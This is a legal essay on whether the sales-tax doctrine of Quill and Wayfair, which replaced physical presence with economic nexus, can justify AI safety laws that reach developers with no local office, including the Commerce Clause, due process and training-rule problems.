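# Quill, Wayfair and AI law: reaching foreign developers by user numbers or revenue

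## Regulating an AI developer that has no local office

Economic nexus is a link between a company and a place based on how much business the company does there, whether or not it has people or property there. American states use the idea to make sellers collect sales tax. They could once do this only if the seller had a physical presence in the state, but the U.S. Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *South Dakota v. Wayfair, Inc.* (2018). Legislators who write AI laws face a similar problem, because a developer can serve a large public from another continent. How far the tax reasoning helps them is an open question. In *Digital Taxation Lessons from Wayfair*, Hellerstein, Owens and Dimitropoulou (2019) expected that the American experience might influence other countries and other contexts. But they were writing about taxes on digital business, whereas an AI law might instead require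 a developer to publish a safety report.

Suppose two million people in one country use a chatbot that a company abroad offers over the internet. The company has no staff, servers or subsidiary in that country. People open the chatbot in a browser, and some pay for a subscription by card. The country's legislature wants every company with a chatbot of that kind to test it for dangerous abilities and publish the results. What entitles the legislature to impose that duty on this company? A US state such as Vermont could face the same question about a company in another country, or about a San Francisco company with no presence in Vermont. In each case the company is a foreign developer, meaning one that builds an AI model or system and has no office, staff or subsidiary in the place whose law is in question.

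### Making the rule, hearing the case, compelling obedience

Lawyers distinguish three powers a government may have over a company: the power to make a rule that covers it (jurisdiction to prescribe), the power to bring it before a court (jurisdiction to adjudicate), and the power to make it comply (jurisdiction to enforce). The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* takes this division from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a summary of the law that American courts often rely on. Different rules govern each power, and a government can have one without the others.

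International law gives countries wide scope to make rules. According to the Restatement, as reprinted in the open casebook H2O, a country needs a "genuine connection" with whatever it wants to regulate, and a substantial effect inside its territory is enough, even if the conduct happened elsewhere. The standard example is competition law, which many countries apply to foreign companies whose dealings abroad distort the domestic market. The chatbot company trains and tests its model abroad, but the chatbot talks to two million people inside the country, and a legislature could plausibly call that a substantial effect. The statute should specify which effects it covers. The company's home country can also claim authority over it, based on nationality, and so can any other country where it has many users. As the Transnational Litigation Blog points out, no rule of customary international law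 ranks these claims, so a popular developer could owe reports to a dozen governments at once.

Even when a rule is valid, a court can try a case under it only if the court also has authority over the defendant. In the United States, due process makes that authority depend on the company's own contacts with the place where it is sued (see below).

Compelling obedience is the hard part, because a state's power to do so mostly stops at its border. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of its guide to international law, gives two examples. American authorities may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if the United States had the right to make the rule and the court had the right to hear the case. But they may enforce a foreign court's judgment against assets in the United States, even when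 the United States could neither have made the rule nor tried the case, because the assets are there. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes recognized the same limit in a 1911 opinion, writing that a state may punish someone who causes harm in it from outside "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power". Our chatbot company has no local building or bank account, so a fine against it has little effect unless the company chooses to pay.

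The tax cases mainly concern the power to make the rule. In *Wayfair*, all sides conceded that South Dakota could tax the sales, but they disagreed about whether it could hold the out-of-state seller responsible for the tax. South Dakota had sued three large American retailers in its own courts, seeking an order that they register and collect the tax. The case did not address how a state could get money out of a company with nothing in the country. International Tax Review's *Wayfair* observed after the ruling that this is the real difficulty with sellers outside the United States. *Wayfair* therefore gives a legislator drafting an AI law an argument about whom the law may cover, but very little help with collecting a penalty.

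Tax scholars use the term "enforcement jurisdiction" differently from international lawyers. Erbsen, in the *Yale Law Journal*, refers to the tax scholars' distinction between substantive jurisdiction, the power to tax a sale, and enforcement jurisdiction, which concerns whom the state can make collect the tax. Stetson University's *State Tax Notes* (2018), a notice of an article by Andrew Appleby and Walter Hellerstein, describes them applying this distinction to *Wayfair*. For international lawyers, both kinds of jurisdiction largely concern making the rule. So a tax article which finds that a state has "enforcement jurisdiction" over a remote seller has not shown that the state can seize anything.

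### Two jobs a number can do

Legislatures put numbers into these statutes for two reasons. The first is to make sure that a company has enough connection to the jurisdiction. A nexus threshold does this by setting a minimum amount of local business that brings an outside company under the law. A hypothetical example is "This Act applies to a developer whose chatbot had at least 200,000 monthly users in the country last year." The second reason is to spare small firms a duty they would struggle to afford. A size threshold does this by exempting companies below a minimum overall size, wherever they do business. A hypothetical example is "A developer with worldwide revenue under $50 million need not publish a safety report."

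South Dakota's number was a nexus threshold, based on a seller's sales into the state rather than its total revenue. The Act covered sellers that in a year delivered more than $100,000 of goods or services into the state, or made 200 or more separate deliveries there. Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, had net revenues of over $4.7 billion, but the Act would not have covered it if it had sent South Dakotans only $90,000 of furniture in 150 orders that year. A craft shop in Nebraska with total sales of $150,000, all of them to South Dakota, would have had to collect the state's sales tax.

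California uses a threshold of $500 million in worldwide revenue to identify the large developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable models. A developer that earns $600 million in Asia and has never had a Californian customer exceeds that threshold, while one that earns $400 million, all of it in California, does not. Worldwide revenue indicates how much regulation a company can bear, and perhaps how much its models matter, but it cannot establish a tie to California. A statute that uses such a threshold needs another provision to establish that tie, such as a condition that the developer offers its model to people in the state.

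A sales minimum can both show a seller's link to a state and protect small sellers, which is partly why the two purposes are easy to confuse. The Supreme Court treated South Dakota's minimum as evidence of a link, since no seller could do that much business in the state without taking advantage of the privilege of trading there. Later in the same opinion, the Court described the minimum as a "safe harbor" for sellers who do only limited business in South Dakota. That protection depends on how much business a seller does in the state, not on its overall size, so it doesn't help the craft shop, even though the shop is a small company.

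The Court also considered the retailers' overall size in its reasoning on nexus. The majority relied on their virtual contacts as well as their sales, and described them as "large, national companies" with an extensive virtual presence. It did not say whether the sales alone would have been enough. A mid-sized developer that just clears a local threshold could therefore try to argue that meeting the threshold does not by itself establish nexus.

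### Two constitutional limits on American states

A country that regulates the chatbot must comply with its own constitution. If an American state regulates it, the U.S. Constitution applies, and most of the relevant limits come from two parts of it.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not obstruct that commerce, a limit called the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies even where Congress has not acted. The concern was that states would divide the country into rival markets, as they had tended to do before the Constitution. A state may not discriminate against interstate commerce, so a law that put safety duties only on out-of-state developers would almost certainly be struck down. A law that treats local and distant companies alike is upheld unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly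 excessive" compared with the local benefit. An even-handed AI law can therefore still fail if it costs developers a great deal across the country and does little for the state's residents. Congress can replace the courts' rules with its own at any time.

Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's survey from March of that year, found no significant federal legislation on AI, while 38 states had adopted AI laws in 2025 alone. An executive order directs the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the *Yale Journal on Regulation* lists the dormant Commerce Clause among the grounds for the planned lawsuits. An essay on the *Harvard Law Review* blog objects that the order risks turning a doctrine that judges apply case by case into "a blunt deregulatory instrument". A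 state that drafts a nexus threshold for AI developers should expect the federal government, as well as the developers, to challenge it in court.

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government, and the Fourteenth bars the states, from depriving a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Companies count as persons for this purpose, so a state needs some definite link with an outside company before it can tax the company or try it in court. Since *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945), courts have required minimum contacts, meaning that the company must have enough to do with the state that a lawsuit there is fair. The Congressional Research Service's *Due Process Limits on the Jurisdiction of Courts* explains that the company's contacts must show that it meant to take advantage of the state's laws, and that it must be reasonable to make the company defend itself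 there. The claim must also be related to those contacts, unless the company is "at home" in the state, which usually means that it is incorporated or has its main place of business there. The Supreme Court had settled well before *Wayfair* (2018) that due process does not require an office in the state, so that case depended on the Commerce Clause.

A chatbot company that sells subscriptions to people in Ohio has fairly clearly chosen a connection with Ohio. That is less clear for a company whose free website merely loads there. The law professor Berman writes in *The Future of Jurisdiction* (2025) that the Supreme Court has never directly addressed jurisdiction based only on internet contacts. Berman would ask whether a company tries to serve a market, regardless of which territory it had in mind, and would not treat the location of its servers as decisive. Berman would also consider the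 company's size, and would move the inquiry from due process to the Commerce Clause, where Justice Samuel Alito has suggested it may belong. These are proposals for changing the law, so a drafter cannot yet rely on them.

### Across a state line and across a national border

Many of these rules exist because fifty states share one country. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the minimum contacts test treats defendants fairly and keeps each state within its limits as one equal among several. The Court declined to apply that test to the federal government because, unlike the states, it has authority across the nation and beyond it. The Court upheld a federal statute that exposed two Palestinian bodies to lawsuits by American victims of terrorism abroad, but it stressed how narrow the statute was and left the outer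 limits of federal power undefined. The government's lawyers had asked the Court not to go further, partly because other nations might respond by subjecting Americans to lawsuits in their courts.

Suppose the chatbot's two million users are Americans, spread evenly over the fifty states, so that each state has 40,000. Under a state's AI law, the state's courts would look at the developer's contacts with that state. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Personal Jurisdiction* explains that thin and scattered contacts may not be enough for jurisdiction in any single state. Under a federal AI law, a court could add up the contacts from all the states. A developer with 40,000 users in each state would have trouble calling its contacts scattered, but one with a few dozen in each might be outside every state's jurisdiction and still be within reach of a federal law. Congress would have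 to say clearly that the law applies abroad, because American courts otherwise presume that a federal statute does not. Some states have adopted a similar presumption for their own statutes, and others have rejected the idea.

Other nations are in a position closer to that of Congress than to that of Vermont. No dormant Commerce Clause restrains them from outside. They need a genuine connection under international law, and whatever their own constitutions require. The European Union already legislates on this footing, and its AI Act binds companies from outside the Union that want access to its market, as Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, note. (The word "state" causes trouble in this literature. To an international lawyer it means a country, and to an American lawyer usually one of the fifty.)

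A US state faces the most difficulty when it regulates a foreign developer, such as one in Seoul. Because it has only a state's authority, it must show that the developer has contacts with that state in particular, just as it would for a developer in Nevada. A court may also count the company's foreign home, and the courtesy that nations owe one another, as reasons against hearing the case. A judgment may be harder to enforce too, because the Seoul company, unlike the Nevada one, may keep its assets outside the United States.

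## What the Supreme Court decided in Quill and Wayfair

A state that taxes retail sales normally requires the seller to collect the tax from the customer. If a resident buys from an out-of-state seller that doesn't collect it, the resident owes the state a use tax at the same rate, but hardly anyone pays it. According to a 2013 California estimate that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Wayfair*, the collection rate was 4 percent. States therefore wanted out-of-state sellers to collect the tax. For about fifty years, the Court let a state require this only if the seller had people or property there, a rule known as the physical presence test.

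### Bellas Hess and the mail-order catalog

The test comes from a case about National Bellas Hess, a clothing company that sold by mail from North Kansas City, Missouri. It had no shop, salesman or property in Illinois, and it did not advertise in newspapers or on the radio there. Twice a year it mailed out catalogs, and customers mailed back their orders. Illinois law treated this as "maintaining a place of business" in the state, so the company had to collect the use tax, keep whatever records the state's revenue department prescribed, and open them to inspection. The statute also made the Illinois Secretary of State the company's agent for receiving lawsuits.

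The company won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Bellas Hess, Inc. v. Department of Revenue* (1967). Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that the Court had never allowed a state to put this duty on a seller who dealt with its customers only by mail or common carrier (a firm that carries goods for anyone who pays). The nearest case concerned a Georgia company with ten local representatives soliciting orders in Florida. Stewart treated due process and the Commerce Clause as posing much the same question, and Illinois lost on both. He worried that if Illinois could impose the duty, so could every other state, and every city and school district with the power to tax sales. More than 2,300 localities had a sales tax in 1965, and rates, exemptions and record-keeping rules varied among them.

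Justice Abe Fortas dissented, joined by two colleagues. He thought the company's sales in Illinois were a sufficient connection to the state. It had sold about $2.17 million of goods there in roughly fifteen months, and its credit business depended on the state's banks. On the burden of compliance, he wrote that local retailers had to do the same paperwork and that the majority underestimated "the skill of contemporary man and his machines". He would have exempted only sellers whose business in a state was minor or sporadic. This is close to what lawyers now call economic nexus, although he did not propose a numerical threshold.

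### The four-part test for state taxes

Ten years later the Court changed how it judged state taxes on interstate business. Complete Auto Transit, a Michigan company, trucked General Motors cars from the railroad at Jackson, Mississippi, to dealers around the state. Mississippi billed it $122,160.59 for three years of a tax on the privilege of doing business. According to the opinion in *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), reprinted in Oregon State University's *The Taxing and Spending Clause*, the company objected only that older decisions forbade states to tax the "privilege" of interstate business. It did not claim that the tax discriminated or that its trucking had too little to do with Mississippi. All nine justices ruled for Mississippi and overruled the leading decision of that kind, because the state could have raised the same money lawfully by giving the tax another name.

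Since then, a state tax on interstate commerce has had to meet four conditions:

- The activity that the state taxes has a substantial nexus with the state.
- The tax is fairly apportioned, so that interstate business does not bear more than its share.
- The tax does not discriminate against interstate commerce.
- The tax is fairly related to the services that the state provides.

After *Complete Auto*, the Court looked at the practical effect of a tax and distrusted formal distinctions. But under *Bellas Hess*, a seller's duty to collect tax still depended on whether it had a physical presence in the state, even just a small office.

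### Quill divides the question in two

In 1987 North Dakota redefined "retailer" to include anyone who regularly solicited customers in the state. Under its regulations, three advertisements in twelve months were enough to qualify. Quill, an office-supply company with premises in Illinois, California and Georgia, was well above that threshold. It sent 24 tons of catalogs and flyers into North Dakota every year and sold almost $1 million of goods to about 3,000 customers there, out of national sales of more than $200 million. It was the sixth-largest vendor of office supplies in the state. North Dakota's highest court considered *Bellas Hess* obsolete and ordered Quill to collect the tax.

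The U.S. Supreme Court's *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992) separated the two constitutional limits that *Bellas Hess* had combined. North Dakota won unanimously on due process. Justice John Paul Stevens explained that due process concerns fairness to the company, and that a court should ask whether the company had fair warning that a state might exercise power over it. A company that directs a deluge of catalogs at a state's residents has that warning, even if it never sends anyone there. The Court overruled its earlier decisions to the extent that they required physical presence for due process.

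North Dakota lost under the Commerce Clause. Stevens wrote that the clause protects the national economy and that its nexus requirement limits the burdens states place on interstate trade. A company can therefore have the minimum contacts that due process requires and still lack a substantial nexus, as Quill did. From 1992 onward, a remote seller could no longer avoid collecting the tax on due process grounds just because it had no office or employees in the state, and the physical presence test survived only as a Commerce Clause rule.

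The division also mattered for Congress, which can let states burden interstate commerce but cannot let them violate due process. While *Bellas Hess* rested on both grounds, Congress may have felt unable to act. The Court said it had now "put that problem to rest" and that Congress was free to decide when states could make mail-order firms collect use tax.

Stevens admitted that the test looked "artificial at its edges" and that the Court might not adopt it if the question were new. He defended it because it was clear. Sellers knew whether they had to collect a state's tax, courts had fewer disputes to settle, and a large industry had grown up relying on the rule. Without it, under North Dakota's law, a magazine publisher who put a subscription card in three issues would have had to collect the state's tax even if nobody there subscribed, and more than 6,000 taxing jurisdictions could have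 made similar demands.

Four justices did not accept that reasoning. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas, voted to keep the test only because it was an established precedent that Congress could change. On due process, Scalia noted that the Court had upheld state regulation of companies based on contacts by mail as early as 1950, and he found it hard to see any principled difference between jurisdiction to regulate and jurisdiction to tax. His remark is useful to someone drafting an AI law, but it comes from a concurring opinion and does not settle what the Commerce Clause allows.

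Justice Byron White would have abandoned the physical-presence test because he thought it had no connection with the free-trade concerns that supposedly justified it. Under the test, a company with one salesperson in a state had to collect tax on all its mail-order sales there, including those the salesperson had nothing to do with, while a company across the border could dominate the same market and collect nothing.

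### South Dakota sets up a challenge

By 2015, Kennedy had come to hold a view similar to White's. In a concurring opinion that year, he questioned whether the Court should keep the physical presence test, given how much technology had changed shopping. South Dakota passed its law the following year, and the Federalist Society describes it as an apparent appeal to his doubt.

The state had a strong financial motive. It has no income tax, and sales and use taxes supply more than 60 percent of its general fund. Its revenue department estimated that the state was losing $48 to $58 million a year because it could not make remote sellers collect the tax. In the Act, the legislature declared an emergency and stated that it meant to apply the tax up to the constitutional limit and that the Supreme Court urgently needed to reconsider its precedents.

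Under the South Dakota Legislature's *2017 South Dakota Codified Laws* (2017), a remote seller had to collect the tax if it passed either $100,000 in revenue or 200 sales in the current or previous calendar year. Electronic products counted, as did goods and services. (A later version of the section, the South Dakota Legislature's *Certain sellers located outside of state required to collect and remit* (2016), keeps only the revenue criterion.) South Dakota counted business that a company had actually done, unlike North Dakota's law, which counted three advertisements as a sign that a company was looking for customers.

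The drafters also tried to reduce the burden of compliance. The Act did not apply to past sales, and it barred enforcement until the courts had settled whether it was constitutional. South Dakota already belonged to the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, which more than twenty states had joined by 2018. Each member has a single state-level sales tax administration, uses the same product definitions as the others, and simplifies its rates. The state also pays for software that sellers can use to administer the tax, and sellers who use it are immune from audit liability.

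South Dakota then sued three online retailers, Wayfair, Overstock.com and Newegg, none of which had employees or real estate in the state. Wayfair had net revenues of $4.7 billion in the previous year, and Overstock.com had over $1.7 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court gave no figure for Newegg but called it a major retailer of consumer electronics. All three easily met the Act's criteria. The state conceded that it could not win under *Quill*, and it lost in the trial court and the South Dakota Supreme Court. It then asked the U.S. Supreme Court, the only court that could overrule *Quill*, to do so. According to SCOTUSblog, the oral argument in April 2018 left many observers wondering whether a majority of the justices would agree.

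### Why the majority abandoned the test

In *Wayfair*, decided on June 21, 2018, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled both *Bellas Hess* and *Quill* by a vote of 5 to 4. Kennedy wrote the majority opinion, and Justices Thomas, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch joined it. Thomas wrote in a short concurrence that he should have sided with White in 1992. Gorsuch, who had criticized *Quill* when he was an appeals court judge, wrote separately to say that he was not endorsing the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine as a whole.

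Kennedy argued first that physical presence is a poor measure of both a seller's compliance burden and its connection with a state. *Quill* had kept the test to protect sellers from the cost of dealing with thousands of tax authorities. But a business with one salesperson in each state had to collect tax in every state, while a business with 500 salespeople in one place and a national website did not, although the paperwork would be much the same for both. Presence also wasn't needed to show a connection with the state. The Court had already accepted in *Quill* that a company can have ample contact with a state without being there, and Kennedy thought the same reasons applied to substantial nexus. This brings the two constitutional requirements closer together than Stevens had left them, though Kennedy allowed that they may not be identical. The paperwork argument shows that the old test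 did not track the cost of compliance, but it doesn't show that the cost is low.

Kennedy next argued that Quill put local shops at a disadvantage. They had to add sales tax to their prices, but remote sellers did not, and remote sellers' goods were in effect cheaper because customers rarely paid the use tax. Kennedy quoted Wayfair's advertising, which said "we do not have to charge sales tax", and described it as a subtle offer to help customers evade a tax they owed. In his view, the Court had created a tax shelter for companies that stayed out of a state while selling to its residents, and this discouraged companies from opening warehouses and shops where they would otherwise have made sense. The Court cited estimates that states lost between $8 billion and $33 billion a year in total. The low figure came from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress,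 and the high one from South Dakota's brief.

The test also treated similar businesses differently for no good reason. Kennedy imagined two online furniture sellers. One keeps a few items in a small warehouse in North Sioux City, South Dakota. The other has a major warehouse just over the border in South Sioux City, Nebraska, and a website with a virtual showroom. Only the first seller would have to collect tax on its sales to South Dakotans, even those unrelated to the warehouse. He thought this made no sense, since the Court's other Commerce Clause decisions looked at the purposes and effects of state laws.

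Finally, he thought that online selling had made the idea of physical presence entirely artificial. Fewer than 2 percent of Americans had internet access when the Court decided *Quill*, compared with about 89 percent in 2018. Online retail sales had reached an estimated $453.5 billion in 2017. A website can leave cookies (small files that identify a visitor) on a customer's computer, and a customer can install a seller's app on a phone. Kennedy asked why one employee should count as a link to a state when these did not. Massachusetts had already proposed to stretch the test by treating apps and cookies on residents' devices as physical presence, and Ohio had adopted a similar standard. Kennedy expected such statutes to draw courts into arbitrary disputes, which weakened the best argument for the test, that everyone could understand it.

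### The case for leaving it to Congress

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, agreed that the Court had decided *Bellas Hess* wrongly. All nine justices thus rejected the original decision, and they split over who should correct it. Roberts would have left that to Congress. The Court is especially reluctant to overrule a precedent that Congress can change by ordinary legislation, and in *Quill* it had expressly handed Congress the question. Three bills on the subject were pending in 2018. Congress could study the effects, set a national minimum for sellers and decide what to do about past sales. Roberts feared that states, once they had won in court, would lose interest in a national compromise. (Most states with a sales tax did pass laws like South Dakota's soon afterwards.)

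Kennedy cited the growth of online selling as a reason to act, but Roberts thought the Court should be careful because the industry had grown up under the old rule. He also doubted that the matter was urgent. The GAO report that the majority relied on found that state and local governments could already collect about 80 percent of the revenue that would be available without the physical presence test. For the hundred largest internet retailers, the proportion was between 87 and 96 percent, and Amazon was collecting sales tax in every state that had one.

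His other concern was the cost to small sellers. More than 10,000 jurisdictions levied sales taxes, and their rules differed in ways that were hard to predict. New Jersey taxed yarn for art projects but not yarn for sweaters. Illinois counted a Snickers bar as candy but a Twix as food, because a Twix contains flour. Someone selling embroidered pillowcases from home could not be expected to know these rules. The GAO had concluded that businesses would face high compliance costs, and the dissent described the software meant to help them as "still in its infancy".

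Kennedy rejected the argument that the Court should leave the physical presence rule to Congress, because the Court itself had made the mistake. Congress could change the rule by statute, but it could not change what the Constitution requires when Congress has not acted. He thought it wrong for the Court to misread the Constitution and then wait for Congress to limit the harm.

The U.S. Supreme Court conceded that the burdens on small sellers might be a legitimate concern in some cases. Kennedy expected affordable software to appear once sellers needed it. He pointed out that South Dakota exempted merchants who did little business in the state, and that small companies could still challenge a burdensome tax system on other grounds. But a threshold only partly protects small sellers, because each state counts only its own sales. If forty states had copied South Dakota's law, someone who sold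 200 pillowcases at $20 each in every one of them would have had to collect tax in all forty, on total sales of $160,000.

### What the Court did not decide

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the retailers had a substantial nexus with South Dakota, which satisfies one of the four conditions from *Complete Auto*. It did not uphold the South Dakota Act in full. It vacated the South Dakota Supreme Court's judgment and sent the case back so that the state's courts could consider any other Commerce Clause objections. No one had yet argued those objections because *Quill* had been enough to defeat the Act.

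Kennedy listed three features of South Dakota's system that "appear designed to prevent" discrimination and undue burdens: the exemption for sellers with limited business in the state, the ban on retroactive collection, and membership of the Streamlined Agreement. He did not hold that all three are required, or that they are sufficient. For drafters, they are the best available hint about what the Court would accept.

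The Court also did not set a minimum amount of business that a seller must do in a state. It held that South Dakota's criteria were enough for these retailers, which easily met them, but did not say whether a $10,000 threshold would be enough. The transaction count is the weaker of South Dakota's two criteria, because 200 sales of a $5 sticker bring in only $1,000. Kennedy treated the Act's minimum as evidence of a link to the state and did not distinguish between the two criteria. But he also acknowledged that small businesses with only minimal contacts might seek relief under other theories. A business with only $1,000 of sales in the state would be well placed to seek such relief.

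### Are sales enough without a virtual presence?

Kennedy based the nexus on "both the economic and virtual contacts" that the retailers had with South Dakota, and lawyers can read this in two ways. On a narrow reading, the Court has approved nexus only where a company has both substantial sales and a strong online presence in the state. Earlier parts of the opinion support this reading, because Kennedy discussed cookies, apps and virtual showrooms at length and complained that the old test ignored "substantial virtual connections" to the state.

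On the broader reading, sales alone can establish a sufficient link with a state, and the reference to virtual presence is extra support. The Supreme Court inferred a link from the quantity of sales, and South Dakota's criteria did not mention websites or apps. The Court also overruled two decisions about companies that sold from paper catalogs. If a virtual presence were essential, one of those companies, National Bellas Hess, could win its case again today even though the Court overruled the decision in its favor.

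The broader reading seems better, partly because Kennedy himself criticized the Massachusetts and Ohio rules. If courts had to decide how many cookies or app downloads amount to a virtual presence, they would be back in the technical disputes he wanted to end. A lower court could still adopt the narrow reading because it describes the facts before the justices.

For most online retailers the choice makes no difference, since they sell through the same website that gives them their virtual presence. It matters for a company that sells a lot in a state by telephone or mail. The Court did not need to consider the opposite case, a company with a heavily used website and no sales, such as a developer that offers a free chatbot.

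## Testing which of the Court's reasons apply to AI

No scholar or court seems to have argued directly that *Wayfair* supports AI laws aimed at developers with no local office. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh come closest, though they do not discuss AI, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Dormant Commerce Clause and Internet User Protections*, part of a draft article on how states regulate the internet. They concede that the case "focused narrowly on taxes" and left the wider question open. But they find its logic consistent with a series of decisions about other online rules, which allow a state to require a business to obey local law when the business knows that it is sending goods or electronic messages there. Anyone who relies on the analogy must therefore argue from the Court's own reasons, some of which apply to AI much better than others.

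### What carries over

Kennedy objected mainly that having an office or a salesperson in a state is poor evidence of how much business a company does there, or of what compliance will cost it. This objection applies at least as well to AI. A furniture retailer has to deliver a sofa to the customer's home, but a chatbot company can serve every resident of a state from one data center in another country. Writing a safety report costs the company the same whether or not it employs a salesperson in Vermont.

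The location of equipment would be an even worse test. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), reprinted by FindLaw, Kennedy mentioned companies that lease data storage in South Dakota, permanently or only occasionally, and doubted that a warehouse should count for more than such storage. AI developers often rent computing power from cloud companies, which can shift work between data centers. If physical presence were the test, a developer might fall under a state's law because a cloud company had briefly routed some queries there.

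The Court's concern for fair competition also applies to AI. If a country bound only developers with a local office, its own companies would pay for compliance and their foreign rivals would not. The European Union wrote its AI Act partly to avoid this. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, point out that the Act's recitals call for a "level playing field" and treat companies inside and outside the Union alike. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. For a company that spends €2 million on a product, 17 percent is €340,000, which is enough to give it a reason to locate abroad. For one that spends €1 billion on a frontier model, €400,000 is 0.04 percent of the cost. So the argument is strong for small developers and for expensive duties, such as a long delay before release,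 but weak where the largest developers only have to publish a document.

Companies have arranged their work in this way before. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe how Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defense to copyright claims. Europeans could use the service, but European copyright law did not cover the scanning because it happened elsewhere. A developer could likewise train a model in a country with few rules and offer it everywhere. The three scholars think companies do this fairly rarely, partly because companies know governments can respond by extending their laws abroad. An economic nexus rule is one such response, and it may deter some moves that would otherwise be profitable.

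Every state has furniture shops, but few states or countries have a company that trains frontier models, so there may be no local rival to protect. Kennedy's reasoning still applies, because he was also concerned about out-of-state businesses that had to collect a state's tax because they had opened premises there. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is based in California and has no offices in Colorado, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. Under a physical presence test, Colorado could regulate a competitor with a sales office in Denver but not xAI, even if both sold the same service to the same people.

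The Court's argument about public revenue is harder to apply to AI. Forty-one states had asked the Court to drop the physical presence test, and Kennedy stressed that state taxes pay for the police, roads and courts on which retailers depend. An AI safety duty raises no money, so the state would have to rely on its interest in protecting residents. That interest is a traditional ground for regulation, but it is difficult to quantify. No legislature can estimate the harm from a developer's failure to write a safety report the way South Dakota could estimate its lost revenue, and this matters when a court weighs a law's local benefits against its burden on commerce.

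*Wayfair* also removed a physical-presence requirement that regulators outside tax had seldom faced. Goldsmith and Volokh, on The Volokh Conspiracy, list several state laws that courts upheld against online businesses before 2018, including a Connecticut law on gift cards in 2007 and a Kansas law on payday loans in 2008. A developer that objects to an AI law because it has no office in the state is relying on an argument that was weak even before *Wayfair*, and it has better arguments about what the law requires it to do.

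### Duties that can and cannot stay local

A duty is divisible if a company can obey it for customers in one place and do something different for everyone else, and indivisible if obeying it for those customers changes the product for everyone. Sales tax is divisible because a seller can add 5 percent to an order from one state and nothing to an order from a state without the tax.

Courts have treated the distinction as important in cases about websites. In 2014 a federal appeals court considered whether a California disability law could make CNN, which is based in Georgia, caption its online videos. CNN already showed different home pages to visitors from different countries. The court found that CNN could turn captions on for visitors from California and leave the site unchanged for everyone else, so the law did not control what people in other states saw.

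Many AI duties would work the same way. A chatbot company can tell users in Vermont that they are talking to a machine, or give them a telephone number for complaints, without doing so in Ohio. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority adopted a divisible rule in 2026. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), the authority's requirements for crediting publishers cover only AI services "shown to UK end users", even though training draws on material from across the world.

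Rules about training differ because a developer normally trains one model and offers it everywhere. Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, contrasts such rules with a California law on pork that the Supreme Court declined to strike down. Farmers could build new pens to satisfy Californians, but training one frontier model for the Bay Area and another for the rest of the country would be a billion-dollar project. A lab could not afford fifty training runs that might each last several months.

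Suppose a developer has 50 million American users, of whom 100,000 live in Vermont. If Vermont taxed subscriptions, the developer would have to collect the tax from 0.2 percent of its users. If Vermont banned a type of training data, the developer would have to retrain the model for all 50 million, train a second model for Vermont, or leave the state. The tax that sellers above South Dakota's threshold had to collect still depended on their sales there. A threshold for AI developers can spare the smallest ones, but a company that barely exceeds it faces the same retraining cost as a company with a hundred times as many local users.

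The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* warns that measures legislators in New York and Colorado have passed or proposed will probably change how leading labs train models. In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law that would require those who develop or deploy AI systems to prevent discrimination by algorithms. xAI argued, among other things, that the law covered development and deployment entirely outside Colorado. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the U.S. Department of Justice intervened with its own complaint, which objected instead that the law compels discrimination based on race and sex.

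Defenders of state laws reply that the internet has changed. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* points out that platforms can now locate their users and switch features on or off by state, and that AI companies already adapt their products to different privacy and consumer laws. This is a good answer for rules about how a finished chatbot behaves, because a developer can make it refuse certain requests or check users' ages in one state. But no setting for Vermont users can remove a book from the model's training data. The essay largely avoids this problem because it discusses existing state laws, which it describes as rules for services that companies provide to residents, while Frazier is worried about rules for training. The difference between the two seems to be less about the technology than about what the states are regulating.

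Sometimes a duty is hard to divide by state only because of a company's own business choices. Amazon made its outside sellers charge a single national price, and an association of sellers argued that Kentucky's law against price-gouging in emergencies would therefore force them to cut prices in every state. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2021 because Amazon could have allowed prices to vary by state. A state could similarly argue that a developer chose to offer one model everywhere. That argument is not very convincing for duties that govern training, because training a second frontier model is extremely expensive, whereas setting a second price costs almost nothing.

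Some training rules may be easier to confine to one state than Frazier suggests. In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, Josephson estimated how likely companies were to follow various California AI rules outside California as well. He put the chance at about 80 percent for a rule on personal information in training data, because the data goes in early and nobody can reliably tell which of it comes from Californians. He put it at only about 20 percent for a rule that applied above a certain amount of training computation. One reason was that a developer could save a copy of the model partway through training, offer that version in California, and keep training the version for everyone else. He also doubted that the public wanted such a rule. California has since adopted a computing threshold, though in a law that mainly requires transparency.

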